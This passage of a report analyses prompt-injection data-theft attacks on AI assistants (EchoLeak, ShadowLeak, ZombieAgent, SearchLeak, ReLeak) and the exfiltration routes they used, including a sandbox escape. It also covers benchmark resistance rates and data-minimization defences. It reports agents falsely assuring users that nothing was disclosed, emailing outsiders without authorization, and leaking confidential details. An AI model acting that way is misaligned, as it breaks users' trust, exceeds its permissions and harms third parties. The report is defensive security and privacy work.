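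Microsoft and the US database disagreed on two components of the score, as the GCVE entry shows. Microsoft judged that the flaw affected resources beyond the software component that contained it, which CVSS calls a change of scope, and that an attacker could tamper with data to a limited degree. The US database's score reflects neither judgment. Under the CVSS formula, the change of scope alone raises the score from 7.5 to 8.6, and the limited tampering brings it to 9.3. "Scope" in CVSS refers to boundaries between software components, so Microsoft was not endorsing Aim Labs' term by giving this rating. Neither score measures how likely an attack was.

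No one is known to have used EchoLeak against a real customer. Microsoft told Goldman that its customers were unaffected, and Aim Labs knew of no victims. On 14 June 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation, although it judged that attackers could automate the attack. This evidence is good but not conclusive, because a victim would have noticed almost nothing and outsiders cannot search Microsoft's logs for traces.

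*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) grades EchoLeak as a weakness observed in a real system, one level below a confirmed compromise. Microsoft's fix closed the routes that Aim Labs had reported, but *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the same team disclosed three more zero-click attacks on Copilot in December 2026. These attacks, together called ReLeak, have also been patched, according to the article.

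### From answering questions to judging senders

Copilot had broad access to data so that it could answer employees' questions, not so that it could judge who was writing, and it was not assessing the stranger when it followed his email. EchoLeak is therefore only indirect evidence about an agent that checks the org chart and the correspondence archive before deciding whether to trust a message. The reason to expect the same risk in such an agent is that it shares a mechanism with Copilot.

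Matsuoka breaks that mechanism into five conditions, all of which must hold for data to leak:

*S* ∧ *T* ∧ *A* ∧ *E* ∧ *R*

Here *S* is access to a secret, *T* is a trigger that starts the harmful behavior, *A* is the authority to propose or carry out an action, *E* is an open exit channel, and *R* is an attacker who can receive and read the result. Matsuoka wrote the formula for models with hidden malicious behavior, but it also fits EchoLeak if the retrieved email counts as the trigger. Microsoft's classifier was supposed to prevent *T*, and the link filter and list of approved addresses were supposed to prevent *E*. The formula does not include the reason an agent has access to a secret, so an org chart that the agent retrieves to check a sender's rank satisfies *S* just as well as one it retrieves to answer a question.

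An agent that judges senders would probably be at greater risk than the Copilot of 2025, for two reasons. Aim Labs' attack worked only if a user asked a question that led Copilot to retrieve the email. An agent that checks every incoming message looks up records when each one arrives, so its input routinely contains both a stranger's text and confidential data. Getting the data out may also be easier. Copilot could not send email on its own, according to Reddy and Gujral, so Aim Labs had to extract the data through the displayed answer. An agent with permission to reply to messages could send the data in a reply.

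Asking an agent to judge the sender may offer some protection in return. Copilot retrieved the stranger's email as background for an unrelated question, and nobody had asked it to consider who wrote the email or why. An agent told to assess the sender has a reason to be suspicious, and it may find from the archive that this person has never written before. EchoLeak provides no evidence on whether that would be enough. The agent has to read an email to assess it, and if it starts following instructions in a hostile email, it may not finish the assessment.

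## Later leaks and how well current models resist

Since EchoLeak, researchers have disclosed several more ways for an outsider to take data through an AI assistant. The four main cases affected ChatGPT and Copilot.

| Case and product | What the victim had to do | Data in reach | Exit channel | Reported and fixed | Known exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShadowLeak: ChatGPT's Deep Research with Gmail | Ask for research on the mailbox | The connected mailbox | Web request from OpenAI's servers | Reported June 2025, fixed August 2025 | None reported |
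| ZombieAgent: ChatGPT with connected apps | Use ChatGPT normally | Connected mail and files | Web requests from OpenAI's servers | Reported September 2025, fixed December 2025 | None reported |
| SearchLeak: Copilot's enterprise search | Click one link | Mail, stored files and login codes | Image loaded by the browser | Fixed June 2026, days before publication | None reported |
| ReLeak: Microsoft 365 Copilot | Ask Copilot an ordinary question | Confidential data the user could open, including email | An image, a generated file or a program run by Copilot | Reported 29 July to 20 August 2026, fixed 17 September to 15 November | None known to its discoverers |

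### ShadowLeak, ZombieAgent and SearchLeak

The security company Radware found both ChatGPT flaws. ShadowLeak affected Deep Research, a mode in which ChatGPT works on a long question by itself, browsing the web and reading whatever sources the user has connected. If the purchasing manager had connected her Gmail account and asked for a report on the week's messages, the agent would have read a hostile email along with the rest. It could then have collected personal details from other messages and sent them in a web request.

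EchoLeak sent the data out through the victim's browser, while ShadowLeak sent it from OpenAI's servers, where the manager's employer could not have seen the transfer on its own network.

OpenAI responded by stopping ChatGPT from adding data to the web addresses it opened. ZombieAgent got around this by using web addresses that ChatGPT didn't have to change. It could also plant instructions in ChatGPT's memory, which carries notes from one conversation to the next, so the leak could continue after the first conversation ended. Radware also showed that an attacker could collect email addresses from the victim's mailbox and send the hostile email to those people.

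SearchLeak, found by the data security company Varonis, began with a link that contained the attacker's instructions, so Copilot did not have to retrieve a malicious email. The victim had to click the link, which led to a genuine Microsoft domain. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* (2026) warns that phishing filters may have trouble detecting such a link. After the click, Copilot could search the victim's mail and files, including any one-time login codes in the mailbox.

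Microsoft had a safeguard that turned risky page code in Copilot's answers into harmless text. According to an account published by the Cloud Security Alliance, the safeguard took effect only after Copilot had finished its answer, but the browser displayed the answer as Copilot wrote it. The browser could therefore request an image, and send the data with the request, before the safeguard applied.

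Microsoft rated the flaw 10 out of 10, according to TechRadar. It issued the patch a few days before Varonis published the details on 15 June. McCann (2026), in *Microsoft Closes Critical Copilot Attack Path*, still considered the broader security problem unresolved. That August, Varonis disclosed CoSnitch, another set of Copilot flaws. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot* reports that CoSnitch combined malicious links with false entries in the assistant's memory, and that Microsoft has patched it too.

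### ReLeak's three exits

The team that found EchoLeak is now called Cato AI Labs, because the network security company Cato Networks bought Aim Security in September 2025. The team returned to Copilot in 2026. On 3 December, Simonovich (2026) announced three zero-click attack chains in *ReLeak*, each a series of steps that ends with data leaving the company.

All three chains start the way EchoLeak did, with an unread email that Copilot retrieves when the purchasing manager asks an ordinary work question. According to Faisal, Microsoft's defenses against prompt injection blocked none of them. The chains differ in the Copilot feature they use to get the data out.

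In one attack, Copilot put confidential data into the address of an image in its answer, and the manager's browser loaded the image automatically. The request went through Bing, Microsoft's search service, which passed it on to the attacker's server.

Another attack made Copilot save a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file containing a link with the stolen data in it. Microsoft's servers followed the link while processing the stored file in the background. Pixel Magazine's *Três ataques zero-click ao Microsoft 365 Copilot já foram corrigidos* (2026) reports that in Cato's tests the data arrived between one and eight minutes after the chat had ended, even if the user never opened the file. A filter on Copilot's displayed answers would not have helped, because the data was in the file.

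The last chain uses Copilot's code interpreter, which writes small programs and runs them in a sandbox, an environment that is supposed to be cut off from everything else. Antipov (2026), in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать*, points out that Microsoft's documentation guarantees that no network traffic enters or leaves the sandbox. Cato's team broke that isolation and had a program send the data straight to an outside server. The flaw's severity score was first 7.4 out of 10 and later 8.6.

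Agents that companies build with Microsoft's Agent Builder and Copilot Studio can use the same interpreter. Antipov notes that nobody has confirmed whether the flaw affected those agents.

It is less clear how much data an attacker could have taken with one ReLeak email. Antipov writes that Copilot accessed confidential information within the user's permissions. That could mean anything the manager could open, or only what Copilot had retrieved for her question. Without more detail, the narrower reading is safer, because news reports on EchoLeak described a wider search than its discoverers claimed.

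Cato's researchers used AI agents to write test cases, analyze Copilot's refusals and adjust the next tests. An attacker could do the same. Aim Labs had needed about three months just to learn how Copilot worked, and if agents shorten that work, an attack's complexity is less of a deterrent than it was in 2025.

### Why closing exits has not been enough

EchoLeak, SearchLeak and the first ReLeak chain all got data out through an image that the browser loaded automatically, with a Microsoft service relaying the request. Microsoft fixed SearchLeak in June 2026. By 20 August, Cato had reported another route through Bing, this one requiring no click.

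The other two ReLeak chains leaked data through newly added abilities. An assistant that only answers questions can leak data only through its answers. Once it can also save files and run programs, its vendor has to secure those functions too, including what other software does with the results. The code that followed the link in the saved document was part of Microsoft's ordinary file processing, and the engineers who wrote it may never have considered what Copilot would put in a file.

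As far as the public accounts show, the fixes mostly blocked particular ways for data to leave and left the assistants able to read as much as before. Copilot still needs the manager's mail and files to answer her questions, and the hostile email can still reach its input. According to Faisal, Cato concluded that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Cato sells protection for AI systems, which gives it a reason to stress the danger, but it also demonstrated three working attacks.

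There is a good case for first closing the routes by which data can leave, because an attacker who manipulates the model still cannot steal data without one. Users also lose little when an assistant can no longer load images from unknown servers. Microsoft uses several layers of defense, so an attacker who gets past the prompt injection filter still has to find a way to send data out. Microsoft applied its ReLeak fixes on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Cato knew of no affected customers or real attacks, which is reassuring but, as with EchoLeak, not conclusive.

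These fixes took weeks or months, however. Faisal dates the code interpreter fix to 17 September, the generated files fix to 11 November and the image route fix to 15 November. Cato made its reports between 29 July and 20 August, so Microsoft took four to seven weeks to fix the interpreter and about three months or more to fix each of the others. OpenAI took nearly twelve weeks to fix ZombieAgent. Until each fix, customers were safe only if nobody else had found the same route.

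### How often models follow planted instructions

A disclosure like ReLeak shows that at least one hostile email worked against a real product, but not how many others would have failed. The best evidence on that comes from tests that try many attacks on a model and count the successes. AI developers publish some of these results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models.

Recent Claude models have become harder to hijack. In its June 2026 report on Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that the model had the best result yet on a prompt injection benchmark from Gray Swan, an outside company that tests AI security. Fable 5 is the same model with more safeguards. Anthropic also found Claude Sonnet 5 more resistant than Sonnet 4.6, based partly on a new benchmark. Sonnet 4.6 leaked all 40 planted secrets in Wei and colleagues' test with matching names, so that result may overstate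 the danger with Sonnet 5.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt injection test it includes. It also cautions that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. Anthropic ran its agent tests on coding and computer use without the extra safeguards it applies in its products, so the results may understate how well those products resist attacks. The tests also do not show how the model would handle a polite email from someone posing as the finance director.

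That kind of email may remain a weak point. In automated behavior tests, Claude Mythos 5.1, also released in September, resisted planted instructions better than before but was relatively prone to accept claims of authorization it could not verify. An agent that judges senders must handle such claims every day.

The most specific recent figure comes from coding. Digital Applied (2026), summarizing the system card for Fable 5, reports a 0.41% success rate for adaptive attacks on that model, compared with 2.09% for the earlier Opus 4.8. An adaptive attacker changes the attack based on how the model responds, which makes this a harder test than a fixed list of hostile messages. The attacker had 200 attempts at each scenario.

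The figure can be read in two ways, and the difference is large. If 0.41% is the share of scenarios in which any of the 200 attempts worked, the model withstood almost everything. If it is the share of single attempts that worked, about one attempt in 244 succeeded. An attacker with 200 tries would then have a good chance of getting through. Assuming for simplicity that each attempt is independent of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

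1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

where *p* is the success rate per attempt. With 200 attempts, this comes to 56% for Fable 5 and 98.5% for Opus 4.8. On this reading, a fivefold improvement per attempt reduces a persistent attacker's chances by less than half.

The fivefold improvement is a single result on one kind of task. Overall, Anthropic judged Mythos 5 broadly comparable to two earlier models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, in its vulnerability to malicious attacks on agents.

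None of these figures can be assumed to hold for GPT-6 or Gemini 4. Models can differ enormously even within one test, as they did in Tan and colleagues' phishing experiment, which is closer to an email agent's work than a coding test is. A company choosing an email agent would need results for the particular model, tested with its safeguards on and against attackers who adapt.

### Why a low rate can still matter

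Attackers can send emails at almost no cost and keep trying. If an attacker emails 1,000 employees whose agents each have a 0.41% chance of following the hostile instructions, about four agents will follow them on average. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one agent does is 98%. One may be enough to expose the staff directory and org chart, because many employees can open both.

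In practice, the attempts would not be independent. If all 1,000 agents run on the same model with the same safeguards, a given email will probably either fool many of them or fail against most. The average is still four, but it might come from a few campaigns that succeed almost everywhere and many that fail completely. That is worse for the company that receives the successful email, and a month with few successful attempts is weak evidence that the next month will be similar.

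An attacker can also test his email on his own account before sending it to the victim. He can set up the same assistant, fill a mailbox with invented records and revise the email until it works. The company then receives only the finished version, so it sees no failed attempts, and a rule that blocks a sender after several suspicious messages would not help. In Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's experiment, an attacker that could revise its emails after each failure beat Claude Sonnet 4.6 in nearly every scenario, though a newer model might resist for longer.

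An attacker who tests an email on his own Copilot account can't be sure it will work on the purchasing manager's, because he doesn't know what is in her mailbox, what else Copilot will retrieve with his email or what rules her administrator has set. Even if her agent follows the instructions, the data still needs a route out of the company that isn't blocked, so models follow malicious instructions more often than companies lose data.

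A low success rate is valuable protection against attackers who make little effort. If prompt injections were as common as Brabec and colleagues estimate business email fraud to be, a company that receives a million emails a year would get 10 to 100 of them. At a success rate of 0.41%, one would work about every 2 to 24 years. This assumes that attackers don't send more, but attackers whose emails rarely work have an obvious reason to send more.

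## What is exposed when each kind of record leaks

An attacker who hijacks a purchasing manager's email agent might get the company's org chart, a list of her colleagues' addresses or ten years of her mail. Part of the org chart is probably on the company's website already, but the mail may contain a supplier's confidential prices and a colleague's diagnosis.

### The org chart

An org chart combined with job titles suggests who can approve a payment, reset a password or open personnel files. ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods kept by the nonprofit MITRE, lists this as information attackers look for before an attack. MITRE's *Gather Victim Org Information* (2020) covers department names and key employees' roles, and reports that Kimsuky, a North Korean hacking group, has collected the hierarchies of organizations it targeted. MITRE's related entry on roles says that they can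 reveal what data a person can access, and that the extortion group LAPSUS$ gathered detailed knowledge of a target's team structures. A catalogue page from the Center for Threat-Informed Defense lists the org chart as information that attackers use to pick a target.

A leaked organizational chart mostly harms the people on it whose access an attacker would want. Someone who wants supplier data would learn from it to write to the purchasing manager or her deputy instead of the company's general address. The deputy becomes a target even if he has never used an email agent.

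Much of an organization chart is often already public, because companies name their senior managers and many employees post their job titles on social media. A leak adds the middle and lower ranks and saves the attacker from piecing the rest together. The leaked chart loses value fairly quickly, because every departure or reorganization makes it less accurate, and an impostor can be caught by naming a manager who has left.

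### The staff directory

Attackers also try to copy staff address lists, according to MITRE's *Account Discovery* (2020). Anyone can read a single work address off a business card or guess it from the company's usual pattern, but a complete list is less often public. It lets an attacker email the whole staff at once or pick out the people who work in payroll.

The directory covers everyone in the company, including people who have switched the agent off. When the purchasing manager connects her agent to it, the attacker can reach a warehouse worker's details without anyone having asked him. Addresses also help an attack spread. Radware's *ZombieAgent* demonstrated this with contacts from the victim's inbox, which contains the addresses of outsiders as well as colleagues.

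Directory entries go out of date one at a time, so at a company where few people leave, a two-year-old copy of the directory would still be mostly accurate.

### The correspondence archive

The archive is the most damaging of the three to leak, and intruders already seem to want it. *A Large-Scale Analysis of Attacker Activity in Compromised Enterprise Accounts* (Shah, Ho and colleagues, 2020) examined 159 hijacked work accounts at 111 organizations. In 78% of them, the intruders used only email applications, although a work account can often give access to many others. Shah and colleagues suggest that either the other applications held little of interest or attackers had not yet learned to exploit them. In more than a third of the accounts, the intruders' activity spanned a week or more. These intruders had to go through the mail themselves, but an email agent would search it for them.

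People put things in email that they would never put in a directory. In another test from *Agents of Chaos*, researchers gave an agent a mailbox in which ordinary messages contained sensitive personal data, none of it marked as secret. They had in mind Social Security numbers, bank accounts and medical details. Someone who was not the agent's owner asked about the emails and then requested the full text, which the agent sent without removing anything.

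A leaked email archive also exposes people outside the organization. A supplier's employee who writes to the purchasing manager did not choose to have an agent read her email and probably doesn't know that one does. If the archive leaks, her employer's prices may reach a competitor. MITRE lists business relationships as a target because they can reveal supply chains and outside contractors with access to a company's network.

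Little of a typical archive is public, and its contents stay sensitive for very different lengths of time. A price matters until the next negotiation, a bank account number for years and a diagnosis for life. About 34,000 Enron emails sent between 2000 and 2002 were still detailed enough a quarter of a century later for Miao and colleagues to simulate how 149 people wrote to each other. A fraudster can't do much with Enron's reporting lines now, but the private details in such mail may still concern living people.

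### Whose request would be believed

The records that help an agent judge whether a request is plausible would also help an impostor write a convincing one. An outsider who has them knows whom to impersonate, such as the finance director rather than the head of marketing, and which recent conversation to mention.

According to MITRE's *Social Engineering* (2026), attackers who use impersonation typically gather information about people and the organization first, and they often choose victims whose job lets them do what the attacker wants. Relationship data shows who already trusts whom, and attackers can exploit that trust from a hijacked account, according to MITRE's *Compromise Accounts* (2020). The Russian group Star Blizzard has used hijacked accounts to attack the original victim's contacts, so a leak at one company can also put its suppliers at risk.

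The main crime that depends on this is business email compromise, in which a fraudster impersonates a trusted person or takes over an account, usually to redirect a payment. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts 24,768 complaints for 2025 and $3.05 billion in losses, second only to losses from investment fraud. Losses have been fairly steady, at $2.95 billion in 2023 and $2.77 billion in 2024. The 2025 average is about $123,000 per complaint, though a few very large cases may account for much of that. For example, a city government in Oregon reported losing more than $6 million before its bank recalled the transfer.

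These figures show what successful impersonation can cost, but not how much of it begins with leaked records, because the FBI does not break the losses down by how the fraudsters learned whom to imitate. In one case in the report, home buyers who were closing a purchase wired over $449,000 after receiving an email from someone impersonating their attorneys. The fraudsters seem to have known who the attorneys were and when to write, which they could have learned from a mailbox or elsewhere. The FBI ties only a small share of the losses to AI so far. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* puts 2025 losses from business email fraud with AI-generated emails and voice cloning at more than $30 million, or about 1% of the total, and reports that the bureau thinks its AI figures could be too low.

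### What the pattern of messages reveals

The senders, recipients and dates of emails can reveal things the emails don't mention. If a finance director who normally writes to his outside lawyer twice a month starts writing to an insolvency firm every day, anyone who sees those records can guess that the company is in trouble, even if each email only arranges a call. Similarly, a sudden run of messages between an employee and the personnel department might reveal a complaint or an illness.

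Systems such as Work IQ compute these patterns in advance, which makes them easier to use and to steal. A list of each person's closest collaborators is far smaller than the archive, so it could leak through a channel that carries little data. The list is also useful to an impostor. Miao and colleagues found that simulated phishing succeeded significantly more often when the attacker could use past messages and the structure of the network. After a leak, the company cannot replace working relationships the way it can replace passwords.

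Leaving a secret out of a reply doesn't always protect it. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) describes a small but important group of failures in which an agent left out the protected fact but included enough context for the recipient to infer it. An agent declining a meeting for the finance director could do this by saying that he is with the insolvency lawyers all week.

An agent's actions can also reveal facts. *AgentTell* (2026) tested agents that operate a web browser. In one session, Claude opened a website's guide for Premium customers, which revealed the user's plan to the site, and then told the user that it had not shared the plan's name. In 34.5% of the 4,663 sessions that leaked something, the agent assured the user that it had disclosed no personal or account details.

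### Leaks without an attacker

An agent can also send records to the wrong person when nobody is trying to steal them. Suppose a colleague forwards a supplier's email to the purchasing manager's agent and asks it to enter the new delivery date in the tracker and confirm the new price to the supplier. The manager has authorized the agent to update the tracker for this colleague but has said nothing about writing to suppliers.

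Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian built 100 email threads like this, covering 50 professions. Each combined an internal task that the user had authorized with a message to an outsider that she had not. The agents had to work out from the email addresses who was an outsider. Nearly all of them completed the internal task, but many sent the outside message too:

| Model | Wrote to the outsider with no stated limit | Wrote to the outsider when told that outside messages need approval |
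|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 65% | 12% |
| GPT-5.4 | 34% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6% | 0% |

None of the threads contained a forged approval or a pressure tactic. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian think the agents extended the permission for one request to the other because both arrived together. The test counted any email to an outside address as a failure, so not every failure revealed a secret, but some outside messages did, such as one telling a recruiter what someone earned. One sentence from the user prevented most of the failures, but the agent must then also stop and ask about harmless outside messages.

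Agents also misjudge what belongs in a message they are allowed to send. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes how the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea tested three agents on 12 routine office and personal tasks. In one task, the agent had to send a meeting summary to all attendees, including two people from another company. According to the internal notes, the agent's side was considering suing that company. A good agent would send the outsiders the agreed points and remind only its own colleagues about the possible lawsuit.

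No agent handled all 12 tasks correctly and safely every time. Between 15% and 58% of runs were error-free, depending on the agent, the set of tasks and the institute running the test. But careful handling is possible, because one agent met every safety criterion in all 60 runs that Singapore did of its own six tasks. The agent's errors in those runs were mistakes in carrying out the tasks.

*Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) reports much higher leak rates. It tested 15 agents on 117 everyday requests in a simulated set of personal apps, including a messenger, a calendar and a to-do list. On average, the agents disclosed something inappropriate in 67.9% of cases, and 12 of the 15 did so in more than half. In a follow-up test, Claude Sonnet 4.6's status update for the user's peer included confidential personnel information about three of the user's direct reports, who had no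 part in the exchange.

Goel and Gurevych used an automated search that favored scenarios in which other agents had completed the task and leaked. They therefore treat the results as a ranking, and the 67.9% is not an estimate of how often agents leak in ordinary use. Claude Opus 4.7 leaked in 13.7% of cases and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 98.3%, though both completed most of their tasks. GPT-5.4 leaked in only 18.8%, partly because it refused 41.9% of the requests.

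Instructions reduced leaks here too. When Goel and Gurevych told three of the models to state who the recipient was and what would be appropriate for that person before writing, leaks fell from 51.7% to 16.2% of the tasks the models attempted. The share of tasks that included all the necessary information rose from 63.2% to 86.3%, so the agents did not reduce leaks simply by writing less.

An agent has more trouble judging what to share when an outsider asks for only slightly too much. *ConVerse* (Gomaa, Salem and Abdelnabi, 2025) tested assistants that planned trips, home purchases and insurance for a user with an outside agent, which kept asking for private details and giving plausible reasons for needing them. Of two 2025 models, GPT-5 gave up the details in 84.7% of these attempts and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 37.9%, but Gemini also completed less of the planning.

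The information most relevant to the task leaked most often. With Claude Sonnet 4, it leaked in 91% to 94% of attempts in the insurance and home-buying tasks, compared with 58% to 72% for unrelated information. The assistant often gave an exact detail where a general one would have been enough. Someone selling houses may need to know that a family wants a guest room, but not that the wife's parents visit every month from Vancouver. A filter that blocks or allows each email would not solve this, because the useful fact and the private one can be in the same sentence.

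### Estimating the expected loss

A simple formula combines the likelihood of an attack succeeding with the sensitivity of the records. For a single hostile email, the expected loss is

*L* = *f* × *x* × *V*

where *f* is the chance that the agent follows the injected instructions, *x* is the chance that data then gets out, and *V* is the value of the data within the agent's reach.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the purchasing manager's agent can use the directory, the org chart and the full archive, which together are worth $2 million to the company. The agent follows the instructions in 0.5% of hostile emails, and data leaks in 20% of those cases. The expected loss is 0.005 × 0.2 × $2,000,000, or $2,000 per hostile email.

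Now suppose the company limits the agent to the current thread, which puts only $200,000 worth of data in reach. The agent has less to check a sender against, so it follows 1% of hostile emails instead of 0.5%. The expected loss is 0.01 × 0.2 × $200,000, or $400. In this example, the records halve the agent's chance of being fooled but make the expected loss from leaks five times as large. With *x* unchanged, the records would reduce that loss only if they cut *f* by a larger factor than they raise *V*. Here, they would have to cut *f* from 1% to below 0.1%. The formula leaves out the records' other benefits, such as helping the agent grant genuine requests and refuse fraudulent payments.

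It also treats the three factors as separate numbers, although they influence each other. Adding records changes *V*, but it can also raise or lower *f*, because past exchanges can make an agent either more trusting or more careful. Giving the agent permission to send mail raises *x* and may also give attackers more reason to try.

Attackers also put more effort into valuable targets, so *f* tends to be higher where *V* is higher. Suppose a clerk's agent can reach $200,000 worth of data and follows 0.2% of hostile emails, while the finance director's can reach $3.8 million worth and follows 0.8%, because the hostile emails he gets are better made. The averages are again 0.5% and $2 million, and using them gives an expected loss of $2,000 per email. Calculated separately, the expected losses are $80 and $6,080, which average $3,080. A company that multiplies averages would underestimate its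 risk by about a third.

One leak can make the next more likely, because an attacker with the org chart can write a more convincing email. But *V* is an upper limit for any single attack. EchoLeak, for example, could take only what was already in the model's input.

Leaks without an attacker need a separate estimate, because *f* is zero when there is no injection. To use invented numbers again, if an agent writes 5,000 routine messages a year and one in 1,000 discloses something that costs the company $500, the yearly loss is $2,500.

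A company will probably also set *V* too low, because it counts only its own losses, and a leak can also harm the many people in its records who work elsewhere. If the supplier's prices reach a competitor, the supplier bears most of the loss, even though it had no say in what the purchasing manager's agent could read.

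## Giving the agent less data

A company can reduce what it would lose through a hijacked agent by giving the agent only the data its task requires. This practice, called data minimization, is also a legal duty in the European Union. Article 5(1)(c) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits the processing of personal data to what is necessary for a specified purpose, as Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li summarize it in *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting* (2025). The duty also covers data about people outside the company, such as a supplier's employees.

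Engineers need a version of "necessary" that they can test. Zhou and colleagues treat it as an optimization problem, which in simplified form is

maximize *privacy*(*x*′) subject to *quality*(*x*′) ≥ *γ*

where *x*′ is the model's input after someone has removed or blurred some of the details, and *γ* is the lowest acceptable quality for the result. For an agent that judges senders, quality would have to include how often a false request fools it.

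### What regulators have said about agents

Data protection authorities began publishing on AI agents in late 2025. Egemenoglu's *Approaches of Turkish and International Authorities to Agentic AI* lists a report from the European Data Protection Supervisor in November 2025, a report from the UK regulator in January 2026, and guidance from Spain and Turkey in the following two months. The Dutch authority warned in February 2026 that highly autonomous agents with broad system access can create serious security and data protection risks, according to Inside Privacy's *Spanish Supervisory Authority Issues Detailed Guidance on Agentic AI and GDPR Compliance*.

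*Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), from the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), gives the most practical detail. It recommends that a company define which data stores an agent needs for each use and let it open only those. The same principle applies within a single task. When an agent answers an email automatically, the step that checks the grammar doesn't need the recipient's name, and the step that sends the message doesn't need to analyze its content.

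The guidelines also say that a company should not let an email agent read unvetted mail, have unrestricted access to sensitive information and act automatically at the same time. The rule resembles Willison's three conditions for data theft but is stricter, because its third condition covers any automatic action, including a change to the agent's own memory. Under this rule, the company must block the purchasing manager's agent from sensitive information and personal data if the agent is to keep answering strangers by itself. Taken literally, that would rule out even the staff directory, since names and job titles are personal data. AEPD presents the rule as a starting point for risk analysis, so a company could argue for exempting a few harmless facts.

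In France, the data protection authority and a government advisory council published a non-binding note on agents on 20 July 2026. According to the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, the note warns that agents with persistent memory build up detailed knowledge of their users and scatter it across several systems, which makes it harder for people to have their data corrected or erased. It recommends a separate memory for each agent and each use.

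### Four ways to reduce the data

The simplest method is to remove fields the agent doesn't need. To check the finance director's identity, for example, it needs his name, title and work address, but not his mobile number. Removing details is easy in a directory, where each item has its own field, but much harder in email. OpenAI has released a filter that finds and removes personal details in text. The *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (2026) reports that if a writer explains that a code word stands for an account number and gives the number later, the filter is more likely to miss the number the further it is from the explanation. This weakness matters for long correspondence, because colleagues who have worked together for years often refer back to old explanations.

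Another method replaces a detail with a general category. "Chemotherapy on Thursday" becomes "unavailable on Thursday", and a supplier's price becomes "confidential commercial terms". The category still shows the agent that the information exists and roughly what kind it is.

A company can also give the agent a fact computed from messages instead of the messages themselves. AEPD gives the example of checking whether an employee is on the guest list for an event. Someone could download the list, which exposes every guest, or ask the organizer about that one person.

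Finally, the company can delete old mail so that no intruder can read it, whether or not they hijack the agent. AEPD recommends strict retention periods that differ by type of data. Deletion is hard to reverse, and the company may have to keep some messages for legal reasons. But it can count the messages between two people before deleting them and keep the count.

Together these methods can shrink the records behind the supplier-list request considerably. The figures in the table are invented.

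| What the agent has to judge | Full record | Reduced version |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the address is right | The staff directory | It belongs to the finance director |
| Whether the request fits his position | The org chart | His role, and his place in the manager's reporting line |
| Whether the two normally correspond | Ten years of mail | 64 emails on 41 different days in the past year |
| Whether he has asked for this before | His past requests and her answers | Two requests for supplier data, both granted |

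An attacker who took over the agent at this point would get a few facts about one working relationship. Those facts can still be sensitive, for example if the correspondent is an insolvency lawyer, but they no longer cover the whole company. The supplier list should also stay out of the model's input until the agent has decided to send it.

Software could also help against forged approvals by searching the manager's sent mail and reporting to the agent only whether the quoted message exists.

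In the invented example earlier, an agent limited to the current thread had an expected loss of $400 per hostile email. Suppose the company adds the reduced facts to the thread, which raises the value of the data from $200,000 to $250,000 but lowers the share of hostile emails the agent follows from 1% to 0.6%. The expected loss is then 0.006 × 0.2 × $250,000, or $300. Adding the facts lowers the expected loss as long as it brings the rate below 0.8%. Whether it would do so for a real agent depends on how much of the archive's usefulness a handful of facts can preserve.

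### When the wording matters

Sometimes the reduced version keeps very little of what the agent needs. Suppose that two years ago a supplier offered the purchasing manager a special price if she kept it within her team, and she agreed in a one-line reply. The finance director now asks for the supplier list with prices. The email really is from him, the request fits his role, and he has received similar lists before. Every fact in the reduced version favors sending the list, but it omits the manager's promise, which sending the list would break.

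The agent could have avoided this only by reading the old message. A count of emails would not show what the message said, and a one-year retention limit would have deleted it. The company could give the agent another computed fact, such as whether a supplier has asked for confidentiality, but only if someone thought of it beforehand. The answer may also be unclear. If the supplier wrote "please keep this between us for now", someone has to decide whether "us" includes the finance director and whether "for now" has passed. An agent that received only a yes or no would not know about that doubt.

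One remedy is to record the condition when it arises. AEPD recommends cataloguing data with labels that can include the conditions on its use, so the manager could mark the price as restricted to her team. The agent would then need only the label, not the correspondence. This works only for promises that people notice and record. For the rest, the agent has to look up the message or ask the manager.

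### How much agents can do without

In other kinds of work, language models can often do without most of the personal details they receive. Zhou and colleagues took 533 prompts containing such details from real chatbot conversations and from medical and legal exam questions. A search program could keep each detail, replace it with something more general or remove it. It started from the most heavily stripped version of each prompt and restored details step by step until the model's answer was good enough. For the conversations, another model judged this by comparing the new answer with the original. For the exam questions, the model had to answer correctly five times in a row.

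GPT-5 needed only 5.7% of the details in the conversations in their original form. The search removed 85.7% and generalized 8.6%. Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, needed 69.7% of the details unchanged. A stronger model therefore seems to be a reason to give an agent less data.

The result depends on software that, before the comparison, put the removed details back into the answer wherever the model had used a placeholder. This helps when a model drafts a letter, because it can do that without knowing the name, but not when it has to decide whether the named person is allowed to have the supplier list.

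The search also takes too much computation for everyday use. Ten details with three options each give 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible versions of a prompt. The search usually stops long before trying them all, but every attempt requires a new answer from the model. Zhou and colleagues use it to establish how little data would have been enough.

Other systems make the choice as the agent works. Li and Xu (2026), in *ToolMinimize*, describe software that inspects each request an agent sends to an outside tool and rewrites it to contain less. If a user asks about the weather near her cancer hospital, an agent may send the hospital's full name and address to a weather service that needs only the city. Li and Xu measure such exposure by adding up a score for each private detail:

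*cost* = Σ *S* × *E* × *N*

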